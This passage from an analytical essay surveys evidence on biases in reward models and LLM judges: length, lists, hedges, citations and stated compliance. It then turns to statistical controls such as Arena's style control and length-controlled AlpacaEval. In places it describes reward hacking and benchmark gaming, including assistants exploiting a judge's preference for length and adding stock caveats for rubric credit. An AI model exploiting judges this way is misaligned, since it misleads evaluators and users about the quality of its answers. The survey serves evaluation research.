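For lists, at least, the skew rate alone can't show that reward models exaggerate the annotators' preference, because it counts which answer scores higher and ignores the size of the gap. A 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of about 0.64 in the Bradley–Terry model. A reward model that learned exactly that bonus would score the list higher in every pair that was otherwise equal, so its skew rate would be 100% even though it had reproduced the annotators' preference without exaggerating it. The results for length and breadth are harder to explain in this way, because there the models usually scored the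 altered answer higher and people usually rejected it.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to give a reward model a strong preference for a format. An assistant trained with that reward model then easily learns to exploit the preference.

### Retraining with counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs, which they made in four steps:

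1. They took pairs from the original training data and labelled which answers contained the feature, for instance jargon.
2. They kept pairs in which neither answer did.
3. GPT-4o added the feature to the answer that annotators had rejected.
4. The reward model trained on the new pair, with the originally chosen answer still marked as better.

They used between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, and for lists and jargon added 250 ordinary examples. The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. Most of the gain came from two features:

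| Feature | Change in skew rate, in points | Change in miscalibration, in points | 95% margin for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth without detail | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the first two improvements are clearly distinguishable from zero, and the larger one depends on the researchers' own verdicts. The retrained models also may not have become any better at judging when a feature helps. The formula for unrelated choices implies that if a model simply chooses jargon less often, with no better idea of where it belongs, its miscalibration changes by

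change in skew × (1 − 2p)

For jargon, where *p* is 0.209, this calculation gives a fall of about 15 points (−25.8 × 0.58), and the actual fall was 17. For length, it gives a fall of about 5 points, and the actual fall was 3.4. Nearly all of the improvement could therefore come from a general dislike of each feature.

Training on the new pairs was likely to make the reward model penalize the feature in general, because the answer with the feature always lost. To learn to ignore jargon, the model would also need pairs in which the better answer contained jargon. A general penalty helps when people usually reject the feature, as with jargon, but not when they usually want it, as with lists.

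Training an assistant on the corrected reward carries a further risk, because suppressing one visible feature may push the model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for every token (a word or part of one) it wrote. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty on length had apparently pushed the model towards confidence.

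Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their corrected reward models on fixed sets of answers and did not train an assistant with them, so they could have missed a substitution of this kind. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a substitution.

### When longer answers lose

Length is the clearest example of a visible feature that can count for or against an answer. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 usually preferred longer answers to three creative-writing prompts. On conversations from HH-RLHF, GPT-4 agreed with people much more often when they had chosen the longer reply than when they had chosen the shorter one. But Saito and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-4 preferred short summaries,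 strongly when it graded each summary alone and weakly when it compared two.

Several newer reward models penalise long solutions to mathematics problems, whereas an older one favoured them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school problems, before and after padding the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. An unbiased model would choose the correct solution equally often with and without the padding. The oldest model could not tell right from wrong at the normal length, but often chose the correct solution once it was padded, apparently because it was longer. Several newer models penalised the padding so much that they preferred short wrong solutions to long correct ones. Fein and colleagues link this to training data chosen to remove the older preference for length. Correcting a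 length bias can therefore leave a reward model just as dependent on length as before.

More recent LLM judges still tend to prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges from the Gemma and Qwen families strongly favoured longer answers, while a Skywork reward model showed almost no preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), LLM judges ranked medical answers 1.31 places higher for each doubling in length, and 3 places higher for six-turn conversations. These estimates compare answers to the same question and account for which model wrote them, but they can't separate the effect of length from that of extra information.

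The effects of length and quality are generally hard to separate when answers are unaltered. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also designed to be better in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. People chose the longer output 66.9% of the time, which could reflect a preference for quality, length or both. Reber and colleagues found that the apparent effect of length on several leading reward models shrank considerably when they compared rewritten answers instead of naturally long and short ones. They suggest that much of this effect may be an artefact of comparing unaltered answers.

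The distinction between information and padding also helps to explain the human results. In all three datasets in *Feedback Forensics*, wordier answers were more likely to win. When Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers without meaning to add information, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. However, the published agreement figures imply that all three annotators agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a clear majority. In Prolific's more recent votes, verbosity slightly reduced the odds of winning (each additional standard deviation multiplied them by 0.96), and participants often praised an answer's thoroughness while complaining about its length.

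A judge can also notice length without rewarding it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked people and three LLM judges to rate responses one at a time for several qualities. Across the 25 models, the LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. But when the same judges rated how well a response adapted to and engaged with the user, correlations with length and formatting were no higher than 0.16. Because the judges rated separate qualities of single responses, length had less opportunity to influence the result than it would in an overall choice between two answers.

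## Hedges, stated compliance and citations

A response can also contain hedges, statements that it followed the instructions, or citations. A judge can spot any of these at a glance, but has to check whether the doubt is justified, the statement true or the source relevant. Citations often help a response win comparisons, at least among the general public, but hedges usually hurt it, which suggests that judges don't simply reward whatever looks careful.

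### What a hedge costs

The most detailed evidence on hedges comes from EMBER, a benchmark introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It is built from 823 pairs of responses to short instructions, such as converting 5 seconds to milliseconds. One response in each pair was correct and the other wrong. Each response had three versions, one plain and two in which GPT-4o had added a phrase expressing doubt ("I'm not sure") or certainty ("I am confident"), so every pair had nine combinations. Five LLM judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the correct response.

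| Judge | Correct choices when neither hedges | When only the correct response hedges | When only the wrong response hedges | Estimated chance of a hedged response against an equally good plain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 94.1% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 58.0% | 90.4% | 29% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 95.5% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 94.9% | 32% |
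| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 96.2% | 35% |

The last column is calculated from the two columns after the judges' names. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 93.3% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of ln(0.933 / 0.067), or 2.63, and an 88.3% chance to a lead of 2.02. With GPT-4o as the judge, a hedge lowers a response's strength by about 0.61, and a response that is 0.61 behind wins 35% of the time. This assumes that a hedge lowers strength by the same amount in every pair.

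More capable judges penalise hedges less, but comparing accuracies overstates the difference. Hedging the correct response lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 30 points and GPT-4o's by only 5. Measured in strength, the penalty roughly halves, from 1.34 to 0.61. GPT-4o usually preferred the correct response by a wide margin, so a hedge seldom changed its verdict. The same hedge would matter more between two responses of similar quality.

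A further test, with pairs in which both responses could be correct, supports this. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, the rate fell to 22.8%. That drop corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6, compared with 1.1 for the same judge in the main experiment.

Claims of certainty did not help either. When only the correct response contained one, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.9%, and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 67.4%. An assertive rewrite was found to flip about a third of pairwise verdicts, but it alters the tone of the whole response, whereas EMBER inserts a stock phrase into plain statements that already sound confident. The result is sometimes awkward, as in "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

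EMBER also includes 2,000 answers to factual questions, which the judges marked one at a time as correct or incorrect against a reference answer. Among 844 correct answers written by GPT-4, hedging reduced the share that GPT-4o accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%. Llama 3 8B's share fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, but Llama 3 70B's fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, so more capable judges were not consistently less affected. Warning the judges that such phrases might be deceptive, or asking them to reason before answering, reduced the effect without removing it.

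Some of these rejections may be defensible. The researchers took the hedges from phrases that language models often use, and more than a fifth of the hedges were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely". A strict grader could say that an answer beginning "I don't know" isn't an answer, and "seems unlikely" can change what a sentence asserts.

The same phrases nevertheless had little effect on people. Nine people marked answers to 100 of the questions. Three saw the plain answers, three the confident ones and three the hedged ones, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively. They too had the reference answers, and they never compared two responses. The result shows that a hedge need not distract someone who is checking an answer against a key, which is much easier than choosing between two answers without one.

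### Newer judges and human votes

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested more recent judges. They took pairs that people had already judged and had Gemini 2.0 Flash make the worse response more assertive and the better one less so. They counted how often this led a judge to change a correct verdict. GPT-3.5 changed 35% of its correct verdicts, compared with 12% for DeepSeek-R1, 10% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The closest comparison in EMBER pairs a hedged correct response with a wrong one that claims certainty. By the same measure, GPT-3.5 changed about 21% of its correct verdicts there and GPT-4o about 4%.

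Both studies therefore found a large effect in GPT-3.5 and a small one in better models. The small effect may be an underestimate, because Zhou and colleagues kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human verdict. Pairs in which assertive wording would have swayed a strong judge were among the most likely to fail this filter. Only 351 of 500 pairs passed it and the other stages of construction.

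However, some changes of verdict are noise. Across all 12 kinds of bias in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points, while GPT-3.5's fell by more than 21. None of these judges is newer than 2025, and a test on current models could well find less bias.

Hedged answers also score lower when each answer is rated on its own. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven language models score answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. GPT-4o prepared versions of each answer with and without phrases such as "I think" and "it seems", and the researchers checked that the content was the same. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. The models' explanations included criticism of a lack of detail in 60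 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones, although the level of detail was meant to be equal. However, a fluent, confident manner may be a reasonable criterion in a job interview, so the penalty may be smaller for an assistant's answers about medicine or tax.

Votes by people lean the same way, but the effect looks modest. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters were less likely to choose a response with cautious or noncommittal framing. *Feedback Forensics* measures how closely votes follow a trait on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. In Arena votes, making more confident statements scored +0.10 and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. An LLM decided which response showed more of each trait. More cautious responses may also have been less useful.

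An experiment can rule out that second explanation. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, randomly assigned 4,927 American adults to different versions of an AI search result. Some versions highlighted passages in which the AI supposedly had low confidence. Others marked both high- and low-confidence passages in different colours. Both designs lowered trust in the information and willingness to share it, even though the text was the same. Participants rated one result at a time, so the experiment does not show how often a hedged answer would lose a comparison.

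### Checking, and what a hedge tells the judge

The people who marked EMBER's answers ignored tone, but the workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors in assertive texts. Wording may matter only when checking is hard, which would explain both results. EMBER's markers could compare an answer with the key in seconds, while Hosking's workers had to search for the facts. The same prediction follows from the signal-extraction argument.

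*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested LLM judges by attaching claims of authority to wrong answers. Models trained to reason at length resisted these claims fairly well on questions of preference but less well on questions of fact. On a chemistry question, DeepSeek-R1 first reached the right verdict, then switched to the answer that cited an authority. The paper suggests that the models defer to authority when they are unsure of the facts.

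GPT-4o's results in EMBER suggest the opposite. Hedging lowered its accuracy on GPT-4's correct answers by 19 points when it had the reference answer, but by only 5 in the pairwise test, where it had none. The tasks and hedged texts differed, so the two drops are not directly comparable, but wording clearly still affected GPT-4o's judgments when it had the right answer. The hypothesis may hold better for people than for LLM judges. A direct test would give the same judges confident and hedged versions of the same answers, with the reference answer available half of the time.

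A judge who cannot check the answers might also be right to mark a hedged one down. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 8 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Only 8 of its 18 hedged answers (44%) are right, compared with 72 of the other 82 (88%), so its hedges are useful warnings. In EMBER, likewise, judges became more accurate when only the wrong response hedged. But training on such verdicts teaches the assistant to stop hedging, because hedging makes an answer more likely to lose whether it is right or wrong.

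Caution can also be a misleading sign of error. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious texts were more accurate, so a judge who relied on this sign would have chosen the worse text more often.

### When a hedge could win

Hedged responses should do better when the judge's instructions give credit for honesty, or when a rubric includes a criterion such as "mentions uncertainty". Neither study measures the size of any such gain. EMBER's judges had to identify the correct answer, so hedging could earn no credit, and Zhou and colleagues' 12 biases include a preference for assertive wording but not one for caution.

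In EMBER, GPT-4 Turbo came closest to preferring hedges. When it marked GPT-4's answers one at a time, it accepted 88.5% of the correct ones with a hedge and 86.5% without. It also caught slightly fewer of the wrong answers when they contained a hedge, so it seems to have been more lenient towards hedged answers, whether right or wrong. The effect was small, and it disappeared on correct answers from another model and in the pairwise test.

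Every pair in EMBER contains exactly one correct response, so EMBER also leaves out pairs in which both responses are wrong, where a hedge most deserves to win. If both assistants give the wrong dose of ibuprofen, the one that tells the user to check the packet has given the better answer. But to a judge who doesn't know that both doses are wrong, the hedge only makes one of two plausible answers look weaker.

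Rewarding responses for mentioning uncertainty would reverse the penalty without solving this problem, because the criterion is presence-based and a single stock phrase satisfies it. An assistant could get credit on every answer by adding "I may be wrong", even when it has no real doubt. The formatted back-pain answer would also get credit with a generic caveat, which would not correct the wrong dose.

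### Why one comparison cannot show calibration

Users need an assistant whose hedges are informative. Suppose two assistants answer the same ten questions, and both get only questions 4 and 9 wrong. One hedges on every answer, and the other hedges only on those two.

| Assistant | Hedged answers | Right when it hedges | Right when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges everywhere | 10 | 8 of 10 | No such answers |
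| Hedges only where it errs | 2 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 8 |

A user of the selective assistant can check two answers and find both errors. A user of the other has to check all ten.

A judge who sees only one question cannot detect this difference, however carefully they check the facts. On question 4, both assistants give a hedged wrong answer, so they look the same. On question 1, both are right and only one hedges, so a judge may sensibly prefer the plain answer, but an assistant that never hedges would have given the same one. On each question, the selective assistant behaves either like one that always hedges or like one that never does. It is better because its hedges coincide with its errors across all ten questions.

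Adding up many unchecked votes does not recover the pattern. Suppose judges do not check the answers, and a plain answer beats a hedged one 65% of the time, as in the estimate for GPT-4o. The selective assistant beats the one that always hedges in 62% of votes (65% on eight questions and 50% on two). But the assistant that never hedges beats the selective one in 53% of votes, because it wins 65% of votes on the two questions it gets wrong. It also beats the assistant that always hedges in 65% of votes. The assistant that never hedges therefore ranks first, even though it gives no warning of its errors.

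Checked answers can be added up more usefully. One standard method treats each answer as a stated probability of being right and squares its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a hedge means 50% sure and a plain answer means 100% sure, the average penalties are:

| Assistant | Eight right answers | Two wrong answers | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
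| Never hedges | 8 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 0.20 |
| Hedges everywhere | 8 × 0.25 | 2 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hedges only where it errs | 8 × 0 | 2 × 0.25 | 0.05 |

The selective assistant now comes out well ahead. This comparison requires a reliable answer key and, in practice, far more than ten questions. An assistant that is right 80% of the time will often get seven or nine out of ten, and even over 100 questions its observed accuracy will typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

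Judging whether hedges are calibrated also requires agreeing on what they mean. If "I'm not sure" meant "80% sure", an assistant that hedged every answer and was right eight times in ten would be perfectly calibrated, but its hedges wouldn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration in the strict sense only requires that stated confidence match accuracy, so a developer who wants informative hedges also has to measure whether they separate right answers from wrong ones.

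Language models don't seem to use hedges with a stable meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated how confident 13 models were when they used a given phrase. They had each model answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the extra answers contradicted the original statement:

confidence = 1 − contradicting answers / extra answers

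If three of ten extra answers contradict a statement, the model's confidence in it is 0.7. Averaging this confidence over every sentence that contains "I think" gives the confidence level the phrase indicates for that model and task.

The averages carried over fairly well to new questions from the same task but less well to other tasks. For GPT-5, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different phrases also stood for similar levels of confidence. Most models ranked the phrases in much the same order from task to task, but largely because sentences with no hedge provided a fixed point at one end. When Liu and Cohan left these sentences out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A judge who reads "it is possible" in one response therefore cannot tell how sure the model was, let alone how often it is right when it says so. (Liu and Cohan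 measured consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong.)

### Saying that the work is done

Both back-pain answers make three points, but only the formatted one announces them. Neither EMBER nor Zhou and colleagues' benchmark isolates this kind of announcement. Tripathi and colleagues' tone experiments did not vary it either, since an assertive tone differs from an explicit claim to have followed the rules.

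A judge can verify "here are the three points you asked for" by counting, but can't tell from the answer whether "I have checked this against current guidelines" is true, because any check happened out of sight. Even a correct dose doesn't prove that the assistant looked it up. If wording matters most when claims are hard to verify, claims to have checked should influence judges more than claims about format.

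The closest evidence concerns claims made outside the response. In one test, Zhou and colleagues added to the judge's prompt a claim that most people preferred the worse response, leaving both responses unchanged. This reversed 44% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts, 20% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 9% of o4-mini's. Claude was much more susceptible to this claim than to assertive wording.

Another test comes closer to measuring the effect of a claim that an answer was checked. Zhou and colleagues put the better response first and inserted a sentence beginning "wait, wait, wait" between the two, which made the second look like the product of further thought. DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 9–12% of their correct verdicts. The inserted sentence contained no information about either response, but some of the reversals may be noise.

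The judges' own explanations may not reveal such an influence. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports an experiment with labels that described a response as recent, or as written by an expert, another person or an LLM. Judges favoured responses with a recent date, and preferred responses labelled as an expert's to those labelled only as a human's. Yet when they judged answers to everyday questions, four of the six judges never mentioned the date in their explanations, so a developer who searched the explanations for this bias would have missed most of it.

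These labels and remarks resemble advice from a third party more than a statement by the assistant, and a judge has some reason to trust whoever wrote the prompt. To isolate the effect of stated compliance, researchers could add "here are the three points you asked for" to responses with three points and to responses with only two. Any gain for the three-point responses might arise because the sentence helps readers by telling them what to expect. A gain for the two-point responses would show that judges had accepted a false statement they could have disproved by counting.

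### More citations, whatever they support

Unlike hedges, citations tend to appeal to voters. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from Chatbot Arena visitors on pairs of answers from AI models that search the web. In a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers, a lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning an otherwise even contest. A lead of one standard deviation in length gave about 58%.

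Miroyan and colleagues checked the quality of citations in about 800 conversations. They had a language model split each answer into separate claims and judge whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters seem to have rewarded both almost equally. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

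This looks like a clear example of legibility bias, because readers can easily count citations but have to open the cited pages to check them. The evidence is only correlational, though. Models that search more widely also cite more, so a higher citation count may partly reflect better research. "Irrelevant" is also a broad category that includes tangential sources and claims that go slightly beyond what the cited page says, so an answer with such citations may still be right.

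Voters apparently paid some attention to where information came from, but they did not simply defer to respectable sources. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better than others with the same number of citations, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages are often too broad or out of date for the question. In one example, the losing answer to a question about sports news cited Wikipedia, while the winner cited a news outlet with more recent information.

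In Li and Aral's experiment, adding references to an AI search result caused people to trust it more, and invented or broken references increased trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree. Participants who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so references did not simply stop people from looking further. The increase in trust was statistically clear on only three of the nine topics, including the effect of AI on jobs but not vaccines or gun control.

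Researchers who judge answers in their own field behave differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* analyses 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited papers. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. A similar lead in the diversity of its sources raised the chance by 1.8 points. The measure of diversity is

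diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0.

The two results are more compatible than they seem. With diversity held constant, extra citations often just repeat the same sources, and a reader gains little from seeing a paper cited for the fifth time. Miroyan and colleagues' estimate does not hold diversity constant, so the difference between the two groups of voters may come from the statistical controls as much as from expertise.

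In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators who had or were working towards PhDs also penalized answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. An increase of one standard deviation in mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. Four LLM judges applied no comparable penalty. Anyone can find a mismatch by comparing the text with the list, but it takes patience.

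### Invented references and LLM judges

Stronger LLM judges are fairly resistant to added citations. When Zhou and colleagues added references to the worse response and removed them from the better one, 28% of GPT-3.5's correct verdicts flipped, compared with 11% of DeepSeek-R1's, 6% of o4-mini's and 3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Citations distracted all four judges less than assertive wording did.

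*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims, with real citations, invented ones or none. Both kinds of citation made the models produce more false information. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. The prestige of the supposed publication made almost no difference, so the models seem to have responded more to the presence of a citation than to its apparent authority. However, the study did not test choices between two responses, and a model that makes mistakes when discussing a claim may still pick the better of two answers.

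*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* tested how LLM judges respond to damaged references. It changed only an answer's reference list, then measured how far the judges' preference for that answer fell. The four judges, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork families, could not open links.

| Change to the reference list | What a judge needs to detect it | Fall in preference, in percentage points |
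|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the words in each title | Reading the titles | 6–20 |
| Moved every publication year into the future | Reading the dates | 6–20 |
| Replaced every year with a wrong past year | Knowing when the papers appeared | 6–20 |
| Swapped the web addresses between papers | Opening the links, or knowing the addresses | 2–4 |

The ranges for the first three changes cover all of them together. Swapped addresses had the smallest effect, which was statistically clear for only two of the judges. Legibility bias predicts this, since a nonsensical title is obvious on the page and a link to the wrong paper usually is not.

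The results for dates fit less well. A publication year in the future is plainly impossible, yet every judge penalised wrong past years by 3 to 9 points more than future ones. The judges may have remembered when some of the papers appeared, or the random years may have made the sources look old. If age was the reason, the judges penalised answers for looking out of date without noticing that the dates were wrong.

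## Correcting for visible features with statistics and prompts

A developer whose judges give headings too much credit can keep the single overall verdict and try to correct it. The developer can estimate from the votes how much each visible feature helps and subtract that amount from the ranking, or change the judge's prompt or the judging procedure. Statistical control has moved some well-known models by ten places or more, but it may also remove credit for real quality. New prompts have brought some LLM judges closer to human verdicts, but those judges favored formatting no less than before.

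### Subtracting style from a ranking

Statistical control adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry model, as Remeli and Hardt did:

P(A beats B) = σ(b_A − b_B + g·z)

Here b_A and b_B are the strengths of the two AI models, *z* contains the differences between their answers in length, headings, bold text and lists, and *g* contains the weight of each difference. The analyst estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes.

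Suppose model A leads by 0.2 in strength and its longer, tidier answers add another 0.5. Its total lead is 0.7, so it wins 67% of the votes. To predict the result for two answers in the same style, the analyst sets *z* to zero, which leaves a lead of 0.2 and a win rate of 55%. A leaderboard with style control ranks the models by *b* alone.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena applied this to its votes. It measured each difference in proportion to the total:

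difference = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

An answer of 520 tokens therefore counts as barely longer than one of 500 (0.02), while 40 tokens against 20 is a large difference (0.33). After putting the features on a common scale, LMSYS estimated these weights:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
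| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, a response that leads by one unit in length wins about 56% of otherwise even contests, and one that leads by one unit in lists wins about 51%. The weight on lists more than triples when length is left out of the model, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The list weight then mostly reflects the effect of length. Any counted feature's weight will likewise include the effects of correlated features that the model leaves out.

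The control left the top of the ranking alone but moved several models below it:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has the largest weight. How far a model moves depends on both a feature's weight and how much the model's style differs from its rivals'.

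Arena (formerly LMArena) still uses style control, and the code is public. Its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found the weights fairly stable over time in data up to July 2025. However, they do not carry over to every task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the ranking of models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

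### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A similar correction had appeared a few months earlier for an LLM judge. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a fixed set of answers that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two sets of answers were equally long. They modelled the judge's verdicts as

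P(model wins) = σ(difference in strength + φ × tanh(difference in length) + effect of the instruction)

where the difference in length is in standard deviations. The function tanh levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is already much longer than its rival. The weight φ is separate for each tested model, whereas Chatbot Arena uses one set of weights for all. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. Setting the difference in length to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the controlled win rate.

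Before the correction, a developer could raise a model's score by asking it for longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. With the correction, the figures were 51.6% and 41.9%. In Bradley–Terry strength, the gap between the detailed and concise versions shrank from 1.80 to 0.39. For a GPT-4 model from June 2023, it shrank much less, from 1.07 to 0.62. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also moved a Llama model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length it was told to aim for. Some of the remaining effect may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out something the user needs.

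The same GPT-4 version, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places with the control for length. Several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues found this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

They also report that the controlled ranking matched Chatbot Arena's better, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (p = 0.07). But Arena's ranking had no style control at the time, and its voters favoured longer answers too. The better match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favoured length more than the voters' did, but it can't show that the corrected ranking gives length the right weight.

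Developers can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except the few that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to brevity, so the controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% without the control. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the controlled rate to 12.2%.

The judge and baseline in AlpacaEval are now several generations behind current models. *Judging the Judges* still counted AlpacaEval among the major benchmarks in 2026 and cited length control as an existing remedy for verbosity.

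### When style and quality go together

The main objection to both methods is that they can discount qualities a careful judge would want to reward. Length and formatting can be linked to votes in several ways. Voters may like the look of a long, tidy answer. The layout may make the answer more useful, as when a list makes a dose easier to find. A longer answer may also win because it contains more good material. The regression gives each feature a single weight that combines these effects, so controlling for the feature subtracts all of them.

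In the example above, suppose that 0.2 of the 0.5 comes from appearance alone, 0.2 from easier reading and 0.1 from additional content. A fair lead would add the 0.3 from reading and content to the controlled lead of 0.2, giving 0.5, or a win rate of 62%. The raw 67% would then be 5 points too high and the controlled 55% would be 7 points too low.

The formula partly guards against this problem. A model whose answers are better across the board gets a higher *b*, so its general ability need not inflate the weight of length. That weight comes largely from how votes change as the length gap between the same models' answers changes. But quality can still inflate it when a model writes more on the questions where it has more to contribute. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where explaining the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

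Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes by users of a chat application, with controls for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that they may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. But models that reason at length before answering are also slower, and in the same data the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. When Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning fell from second place to seventh, while the version without it fell only to fourth. Part of that drop may have come from penalizing extended reasoning. With all the controls, the reasoning version fell only to third.

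Tone raises the same difficulty. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds two style features, the number of emojis and a tone label assigned by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes the second result to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Subtracting the effect of tone from those votes would remove credit for doing what the user asked.

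Position is much easier to correct for, because appearing on the left can't make an answer better, so the correction doesn't remove real differences in quality. In May 2026, Arena found that voters in one of its newer voting modes favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to account for this.

The control also adjusts only for features the analyst has counted. For the back-pain answers, controlling for Arena's features would cancel the advantage of the headings, but the generic caveat and the phrase "As you asked" would keep any influence they had. The plain answer also wouldn't get any more credit for the correct dose. An LLM can label some features that are hard to count, as Arena does with tone, but its labels may be biased too.

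LMSYS does not treat style as worthless. It published the controlled ranking beside the ordinary one so that readers could see both, called its analysis observational, and planned randomised trials. Dubois and colleagues defend length control as the answer to a specific question, and they list as a limitation its assumption that someone wants to compare models at equal length. Length control also has a practical defence, because anyone can make a model wordier with one line of instructions, so a ranking that rewards length encourages padding. Removing that incentive may be worth losing some credit for useful detail.

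Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, propose subtracting less. They assume that

LLM judge's score = β × human score + γ·X

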